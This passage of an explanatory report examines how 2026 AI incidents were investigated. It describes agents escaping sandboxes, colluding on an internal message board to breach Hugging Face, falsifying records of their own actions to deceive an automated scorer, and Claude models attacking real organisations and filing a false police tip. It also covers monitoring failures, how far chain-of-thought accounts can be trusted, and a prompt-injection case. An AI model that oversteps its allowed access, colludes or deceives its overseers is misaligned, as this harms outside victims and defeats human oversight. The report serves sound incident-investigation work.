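# Investigating harmful AI incidents: outside investigators and access to the models involved

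## What an investigation of an AI incident has to establish

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted against the intentions of its developer or user in a way that could have caused harm. An investigation has to establish what the system did, why, and whether it would do the same again. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an incident more narrowly, as an event that actually harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm counts only as a hazard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD definition. The wider definition suits investigators better, because an agent that leaves its test environment and happens to damage nothing raises the same questions about its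 behaviour as one that does a great deal of damage.

Most of the systems involved are language models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one point in training. An agent is one running copy of a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, and takes many steps towards a task. Thousands of agents can run from the same weights at once, each on its own task. A transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and the tools' outputs. The chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts, and it may not reflect what drives the action.

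Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment with no open route to the internet or to the developer's other systems. Many of these tests measure capability, meaning what a model is able to do. An incident investigation is mostly about propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave under given conditions. Knowing that a model can break into a server doesn't help an investigator much in judging how likely it is to do so when nobody wants it to.

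### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes and, to measure their full ability, switched off the filters that normally block offensive cyber work. Agents began reaching the public internet on July 8, and between July 11 and July 13 they compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI says that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It reports no effect on its own customers' data.

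About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, the internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that some 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on July 19, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on July 21.

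Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs from its own records and on July 30 disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had reached real organisations (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*). In August it found a fourth, from January 2026. All four happened in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude in every prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The models involved were Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an unreleased Anthropic research model and, in the January case, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Each run involved one agent, whereas the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds,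 and that difference affects almost everything an investigator can do afterwards.

### Security forensics and behavioural investigation

An event like these leads to two inquiries. Security forensics, the older kind, tries to establish what the intruder accessed, by what route, and whether the victim has closed that route, as after any break-in. A behavioural investigation tries to establish what the model behind the intrusion was trying to do, what it understood about its situation, and whether it would have gone further.

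Investigators can establish much of what happened in an incident without knowing which model was involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the site. Hugging Face also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. At that point it did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

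People tend to infer motives from logs of this kind. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical postmortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while it worked out what it could do. OpenAI (2026) gave a more specific motive in its July 21 disclosure, saying that the models had gone after the test solutions to cheat on the benchmark. Five weeks later, METR reached a different view from about 1,300 transcripts, which was that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and a stolen answer key would be of little use for such tasks.

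In all three readings, the agents had a narrow goal and no wish to do damage for its own sake. The readings differ on whether the agents were stealing answers or working together by the hundreds to deceive whatever grades them. This matters for the remedy, because guarding the answers better can help prevent theft but does nothing about coordinated deception. METR's reading has better evidence because it draws on the transcripts, the only source that contains the agents' reasoning. However, METR had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents and warns that some of those agents' errors probably went uncaught.

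OpenAI kept the two inquiries separate. It engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and METR and Redwood to assess the models' behaviour. Its report covers the lessons for security and the lessons for alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) in separate chapters. METR agreed that its assessment would not cover the extent of the compromise or the effectiveness of safeguards.

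Investigators still need to examine a model's propensity for harmful behavior after they have explained how it got the opportunity to act. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as it intended. That is very likely true, but it explains only how the models got the opportunity. The next misconfiguration will be different, and what a model does then will depend on its propensity, which fixing the network does not change.

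### METR's questions and the evidence for each

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a proposal for what a behavioural investigation should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out METR's questions in two groups. The first group is about the scope and character of the misbehaviour, and the second is about its root cause, meaning whatever in the training, instructions, environment or safeguards produced it.

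METR also listed what outside researchers would need to be able to do: run every model involved, read complete transcripts or use the environments in which the incident happened, interview staff, and search the training data. They would search it with classifiers, which are AI models given a written instruction to flag, for example, every case in training that resembles the incident. For the most thorough work, METR adds ablations, in which the developer removes part of the training data, trains the model again and checks whether the behaviour changes. Most of these kinds of access help answer only some of the questions.

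| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| *Scope and character* | |
| Which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards on? | Run records, and the staff who set up the evaluation |
| How did the agents' reasoning change over the incident? | Complete transcripts with the chain of thought |
| Did they take active steps to deceive people? | Transcripts, and a second record to check them against |
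| Did different agents collude? | Transcripts of all the agents, and the messages between them |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | A runnable model and a realistic environment |
| *Root cause* | |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | Training data, classifiers to search it, ablations |
| Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly? | Training records, and ideally checkpoints from different dates |
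| Would the developer's planned fix remove the cause? | The model before and after the fix, and staff who can explain the change |

The other questions in the first group are about what happened, and a good enough record settles them. The "something worse" question is about what would have happened in a different situation, so even a complete transcript of the incident can't answer it. Someone has to put the model in a different situation and observe what it does.

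METR and OpenAI agreed that METR's August investigation would address seven questions: which models took part and whether OpenAI had meant them for release; what instructions the agents had; what they did and in what order; how they reasoned; whether they concealed their actions; whether they collaborated; and whether the benchmark itself had contributed, a question OpenAI asked METR to add. METR did not examine three topics from the July proposal: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training and how OpenAI might correct it.

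An investigator can answer all seven questions from transcripts, the agents' messages and conversations with staff, all of which METR had. Two of the three missing topics depend on a runnable model or on training data. METR could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had switched off and encrypted after the incident. Outsiders can't easily tell whether METR's access determined the scope of the investigation or the reverse. Time surely affected the scope too, since METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

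The remaining topic, the broader pattern, requires records of other incidents, which METR had already begun to compile. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information about their most capable internal models for the report. Some agents broke out of sandboxes or gave themselves permissions they were not supposed to have. Others fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, meaning runs outside their developer's knowledge or control, though not to make them highly robust.

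METR (2026) rates each incident on overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, for instance by getting around a safeguard or using resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness covers what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence, including lying to users and choosing methods less likely to be discovered. The Hugging Face attack would clearly rate high for overreach, but its deceptiveness is harder to judge. Agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, their written reasoning always described the automated scorer as the target, never a person. That could count as mitigating, or it could matter little, since people rely on the same records.

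The 44 known cases show that the Hugging Face incident was not a freak event, but nobody can work out how often such cases occur without knowing how many runs the companies reviewed and how many cases they missed.

### An intruder that investigators can run again

After an AI incident, the developer normally still has the model's weights, so it can load the same checkpoint, give it the transcript up to any chosen step, and let it continue from there. It can repeat this a hundred times if necessary, changing one piece of evidence in half the runs. By contrast, investigators of an ordinary breach usually never meet the intruder. Air crash investigators may have the wreckage, the flight recorder and perhaps a surviving pilot. They can put another pilot in a simulator, but they cannot return the original pilot to the minute before the mistake with no memory of what followed.

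Being able to rerun the model helps investigators because its output varies from run to run, and a single transcript shows only one of the things it might have done. For example, an unreleased Anthropic research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real. Judging by that transcript alone, the model seems to have stopped on moral grounds. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the runs, and Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

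In practice, the advantage holds only if somebody has kept the weights and is willing to run them, and if the circumstances can be reproduced. A single agent with a misconfigured network is much easier to set up again than a thousand agents that had been leaving each other messages for days.

Investigators also have to judge how far to trust a model's account of its own motives. A model gives one account in its chain of thought and will give another if someone questions it afterwards. In its July disclosure, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on Claude regularly saying so in its chain of thought, and has since withdrawn the claim. It now holds that the models' reasoning was biased towards the simulation explanation despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made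 strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Questioning after the event did not settle the matter either. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and it was readier to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its replies.

The chain of thought can still be useful evidence. In the Hugging Face case, agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and then joined it. Such a statement deserves more weight than Claude's talk of simulations because it does nothing to justify what the agent went on to do. A court gives more weight to an admission than to an excuse for roughly the same reason. The comparison is limited, because what a model writes also depends on what its training rewarded. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them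 to hide the cheating. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which removes one reason for a model to keep its reasoning presentable. To judge how far to trust a chain of thought, an investigator therefore has to know something about how the developer trained the model.

### The framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan

Ezell and colleagues published their framework in August 2025, almost a year before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became known. They took their method from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, from an organisation's habits to one person's mistake. They propose three kinds of cause for incidents involving AI agents.

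System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear or impossible task, a tool with too many permissions, or misleading or malicious information. Cognitive errors come last in the chain, closest to the harm, and occur when the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly, or carries out its choice badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe flaws in observable behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind.

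They then match each kind of cause to evidence, much as METR's list does. Reasoning traces and records of the model's actions can help identify all three kinds of cause. Change logs and internal documentation help only with system factors, and details of the tools help only with contextual factors. Access to the model itself, along with its exact version and settings, is mainly useful for reconstructing the incident.

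In 2025 security researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, expose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues, who use this case as their worked example, could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's own requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Only the reasoning traces and logs, which were not public, could show which fault had occurred.

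The Hugging Face attack fits the scheme fairly well. One of OpenAI's researchers pointed out to METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have been a system factor. The context included a benchmark whose creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and then a stream of requests from other agents. The agents had noticed and understood the limits of their task, so their cognitive error was in the decision.

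This framework has two gaps. The term "decision-making" covers both a clumsy plan and a willingness to harm outsiders, and the framework gives investigators no way to ask how far that willingness extends. The framework also treats incidents one agent at a time. It allows for several models as parts of one system, but it wasn't built to handle agents that find each other without anyone's permission and divide up the work. METR's questions about worse behaviour and about collusion fill these gaps.

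Ezell and colleagues go further than METR on what developers should do before an incident. They recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for an initial period, and longer when an investigation requires it, log the changes in every new version of a model, and prepare secure ways for investigators to use the model. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default. Anthropic's January 2026 incident came to light only in August, in transcripts of its own evaluations, which would have been gone by then if Anthropic had kept them for no more than 30 days.

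## How developers examine their own incidents

When a developer learns that one of its models may have attacked someone, it has to work out which model did it, stop the activity, tell the victims, look for other cases, explain the behaviour and publish its findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both went through this in the summer of 2026. Judging by what they published, they were quick at tasks that relied on searching their own data, but much worse at recognising what they saw.

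### Detection

OpenAI had warning signs of the Hugging Face attack for almost two months. The agents got out of their sandboxes through Artifactory, a server on OpenAI's research network that let them install software packages without using the internet. On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a missing file. Within a day other agents had begun to find such notes, and they later added their own. By May 26 agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, OpenAI says, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it.

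A better chance came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected a port scan inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The day before, agents had given themselves administrator rights over Artifactory, and they used those rights until their traffic brought the server down late on July 4. Responders did not find the unauthorised account and the plug-ins the agents had installed until they were repairing the server. They rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew of, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

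The monitoring worked in June, and the people who read its output understood the mechanics of the activity but misjudged how much it mattered. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. It is not clear that more monitoring would have fixed this. OpenAI also claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but an alert also reached people on June 27. The more promising change is that OpenAI now expects the people who receive an alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the default was to let the run continue.

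The alert that eventually led to a response came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, though nobody connected it with Hugging Face at the time. It concerned unusual use of Artifactory's credentials inside OpenAI's cloud systems. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's stores of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

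Anthropic didn't detect its three incidents until it went looking for them. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began its review on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had spent months building up its monitoring of coding agents inside the company, but it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

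The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions either. PyPI, the public registry where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, removed the package within about an hour, but its automatic systems could not trace it to an evaluation at Anthropic. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, these incidents would probably never have been discovered. This is the best argument for having developers investigate themselves, and also a reason to worry about developers that don't.

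### Attribution and containment

OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder was its own AI when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies made the connection on July 20 by comparing stolen credentials. The agents had been keeping credentials and attack tools in someone else's account at an outside storage service that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI preserved the files as it removed them, and its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The match would have been much harder to make if OpenAI had wiped the account without saving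 the files, or if Hugging Face had kept a poorer record of what the intruder took.

Each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's reconstruction of more than 17,000 recorded events covers what the intruder did on the company's systems, and OpenAI's chronology adds what happened on the agents' side. On July 10 an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a data file designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal its configuration and credentials when it opened the file, and three minutes later a server did. By 16:07 UTC agents were running commands on Hugging Face's production machines, and in under 13 hours they went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face could see the uploads and commands, but not the message board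 inside OpenAI's network, where agents in separate test runs shared the stolen credentials.

Only OpenAI could say which model had done what. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol's actions separately, and they are few but not trivial. One agent running on that model repeated the attack on another Hugging Face server and tried to widen its access, but the server blocked the attempt. Another took a stolen credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. Customers use GPT-5.6 Sol every day, though with safeguards that these tests left out, so OpenAI has an obvious interest in how blame is divided between that model and the unreleased internal research model. METR's count of the agents running on each model supports OpenAI's account of which model did what.

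Attribution was simple for Anthropic because it started with its own transcripts and knew which model had produced each one. The hard part was reaching the victims.

For OpenAI, stopping the benchmark was easier than finding every running copy of the models. In the first hours of July 20, its responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages. By July 23 staff had reported all workloads of the model family shut down, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it found one more checkpoint of the same family that was still receiving a little traffic. OpenAI needed nine days to find all the copies of a model it considered dangerous, which shows that it did not have a good inventory of its own models.

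Containment can also destroy evidence. Before rebuilding Artifactory in July, OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, which held the agents' messages. It later wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines in its research cluster, and it doesn't say whether it copied their data first.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since resumed them with an added classifier that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person. For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

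### Telling the victims

| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told the victim | Developer went public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Three Claude incidents | From April | July 24 | July 27 (two of three reached by July 30) | July 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 incident | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
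| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

In most of these cases, almost all of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Once OpenAI had linked its agents to the July attack on Hugging Face, it told the company the same day. OpenAI does not say when it told Hugging Face or the affected users about an earlier incident on May 26, when agents in a separate training workload used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository on the site and run a relay there for reaching the internet. OpenAI has found no connection between that incident and the July attack.

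The Philadelphia case is different because Anthropic waited after it learned what had happened. Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Late on the evening of July 18, it came to a police page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic's instructions did not forbid Claude to submit forms, though they did forbid it to log in, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive.

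Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Their complaint covers both the 72 days in which Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the submission and the nine more days in which Anthropic chose not to tell the police. In July it took only three days to notify the organisations that Claude had broken into. The police had a strong claim to hear first, because they had a false witness in an open murder case. Anthropic may have wanted to inform everyone at once, since its October report involved several federal, state and local agencies and it also briefed the White House.

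The police department's website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators and did no harm. Officials have not explained why it was flagged. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of its October cases as minimal, which seems fair, but the tip's impact was minimal because of the department's spam filter.

### The search for further cases

Anthropic first searched the 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents across six of them. Four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company. Anthropic used AI agents for this search and finished it within a day, but the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic says its staff found these transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR.

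SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times but couldn't. It then looked for another way to finish the task, and on a machine belonging to an outside organisation it found a password and made itself administrator. It also viewed one person's personal information and changed settings to make its access easier. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, partly because the model tried to quit. That seems a reasonable judgement of the model, but the incident reflects poorly on the evaluation, which gave the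 model no way to stop.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

The search recovered all four known cases, which is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic designed it with those cases in mind, so this is a weak test of whether it would catch something unfamiliar. Having Claude judge Claude is also a problem. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the original incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. A search for network addresses doesn't depend on the model's account of events, which is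 a good reason to run it first, but the second pass still relied on an AI's judgement.

On October 9 Anthropic published another batch of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculation. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy. Mythos 5 got data that a local government charges for by using access tokens that the government's property map sends to every visitor's browser. Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. It also notes that many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

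Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the four attacks, so they are consistent with its September result of "nothing of similar severity". But they show how much that result depended on Anthropic's threshold for severity, which excluded a false witness statement to the police and commands run on a university's server without permission. Anthropic says it will disclose more cases as it scans more transcripts, including those of its own staff's use of Claude.

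A developer that searches only its own evaluations can miss incidents that happen elsewhere. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts from that test when it published its September findings.

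### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic attributed the three incidents to Claude's belief that the systems it attacked were simulated. It concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the code and set-up around the model.

Anthropic was already writing of "motivated reasoning" on August 31, and in its September 9 assessment it settled on two faults in the models themselves, biased reasoning and recklessness. It defines biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying what the model is doing, and recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. A model can have one fault without much of the other. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was mainly reckless. It correctly recognised that its target was a real company,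 so it had little need to explain the evidence away. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company and the fictional target had the same name, and it attacked without checking.

The July explanation was based on taking Claude's chain of thought at face value. When a model writes "this is a simulation" just before it attacks, the sentence may record a belief that led to the attack, or it may be a justification for an attack the model was going to carry out anyway. The two look the same in a transcript, so an investigator needs evidence beyond the model's own statements to tell them apart.

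Anthropic looked for such evidence in the case of Mythos 5. It showed each output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the preceding transcript, and asked whether the output pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, so the model was evidently able to recognise the real internet. During the incident, however, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the remaining 27%.

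This comparison is weaker evidence of bias in the model than it seems, because the copies had not seen the prompt saying there was no internet access. Given that prompt from a trusted source, it was reasonable to treat even realistic evidence as part of a simulation. Some of the gap between 79% and 1% may therefore come from the false premise Anthropic supplied rather than from bias in the model.

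In a further test, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the malicious package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to around 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400, even as evidence that the internet was real accumulated. A false premise at the start can explain why a model is slow to change its mind, but it can't easily explain why this model was more open to the truth early on than later.

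These answers are also statements by the model, but Anthropic can learn from how they change without believing any of them. Anthropic also tested the model's behavior directly by editing the transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then wrote more often that the systems might be real, but it continued the attack about as often as before. If belief in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the model continue less often.

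Anthropic does not claim that Mythos 5 lied. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and only weak signs, from tools that examine the model's internal activity, that what the model wrote differed from its internal state. Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is defensible, since one of the tools for reading a model's internals can report things that aren't there. But the revised diagnosis still rests largely on the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July, although Anthropic now uses it more carefully.

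Much of the evidence against the first explanation, false belief, was already in the July report. Anthropic reported there that Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then changed its conclusion, partly because the system clock showed 2026. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real in all four of its runs, and that none of the runs had stopped for that reason. False belief therefore never explained Opus 4.7's behaviour well. Anthropic blames its haste to disclose, and more time did bring better experiments, but part of the error came from misreading facts it already had.

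By October, Anthropic was more careful. In the report covered by *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), it cautions that a model's own explanations cannot reliably establish its motives. It says that in the case of the Philadelphia tip, Claude seemed from the transcript to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but that this view may change with further analysis.

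### What the companies chose to publish

OpenAI's 38-page technical report of August 26 describes the break-in in great detail, giving times to the minute, naming the vulnerabilities and explaining how the agents combined them. This information is useful to other companies that have to defend their systems. OpenAI also admits in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

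The report gives much less detail about OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing its handling of alignment incidents. The report states that on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, but not what they knew about the message board's history, whom they consulted or whether anyone had authority to overrule them. It also doesn't state how many agents took part. That figure comes from METR's investigation, published at the same time.

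OpenAI also reports some of its most favourable results without the figures needed to judge them. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. It found that the attack rate can fall by more than 99% when the model runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products, but it does not give the starting rate or the number of runs. If the model had attacked in half of its runs, a 99% drop would still leave one attack in every 200 runs.

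CrowdStrike's involvement does not fill these gaps. OpenAI says that outside lawyers retained the firm as one of the experts assisting them, but it does not specify which findings CrowdStrike confirmed. The report contains no separate statement from the firm, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the results.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The full attack was certainly unusual, but several of these conditions were part of the normal working environment. By OpenAI's own figures, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents had also begun leaving each other notes in May, in training runs unrelated to the benchmark.

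Anthropic's first account had a similar slant. In July, when it listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, it claimed that its failures were mainly operational and noted that its most recent model had stopped of its own accord. Both points favoured Anthropic, and it has since withdrawn the first and heavily qualified the second. To its credit, it made these corrections itself, publicly and within six weeks, and the corrected account was worse for its reputation. The prospect of METR reading the same transcripts may have encouraged candour, although Anthropic had begun to revise its diagnosis before it announced a signed agreement with METR.

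Anyone else would find it hard to match what the developers did in these weeks. An outside team could not have shut down the models, and it would have needed months of negotiation to search 481 million transcripts. But the two companies' worst errors were errors of judgement by people who had the relevant facts, and a second reader can help with those. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can analyse it themselves. OpenAI's report quotes one of the agents' messages but includes no complete transcript, so outsiders who doubt the company's interpretation of the agents' motives have to rely on what METR was able to see.

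## Reconstructing events from transcripts and logs

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack using a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the chain of thought. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, agents had falsified parts of some of them, and the material was far too long for a team of three to read. The team had to work out how far it could trust both the records and the AI agents that did most of the reading. As a result, some of its findings are much better supported than others.

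The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Three had short factual answers: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and whether the benchmark contributed. The investigators did most of their work on the other four, which were about the sequence of events and the agents' reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, but almost all of the transcripts date from July 7 or later.

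### Three visits to OpenAI

The team planned one two-day visit. OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in all, and the report changed substantially each time.

| Visit | New material | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board | The team wrote a first draft but warned that it could not draw confident conclusions |
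| August 5–6 | More time with the same data and with the staff who knew how OpenAI had assembled it | The team decoded files from the board, estimated when actions took place, and found that its transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts of agents that had been in contact with the board, some of which the team already had | The team could follow projects from one agent to the next, and it discovered the falsified entries |

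The third visit nearly didn't happen. On August 3 METR sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it as long as the report described the gap. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It changed its mind after the second visit, when METR's draft reported how little of the attack the transcripts covered and OpenAI's own check confirmed it. A report based on the first two visits would have left out the falsified transcripts and been vaguer about the agents' aims. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of those aims "shifted greatly" during the last visit.

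An early misunderstanding shows why the extra transcripts mattered. PHASEONE, a word that appeared all over the board, was a name, but the investigators at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. The agent that founded the board had named itself after its task, and a second agent with the same task, which became one of the board's main organisers, had taken a similar name. Once the team had nearly all the transcripts, it could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

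The team could check its work against the data only while it was at OpenAI. It added some episodes to the report after leaving, and says in those places that it couldn't confirm the details. In one case it lost track of which agent had written a passage it quotes.

### How the selection of records shaped the findings

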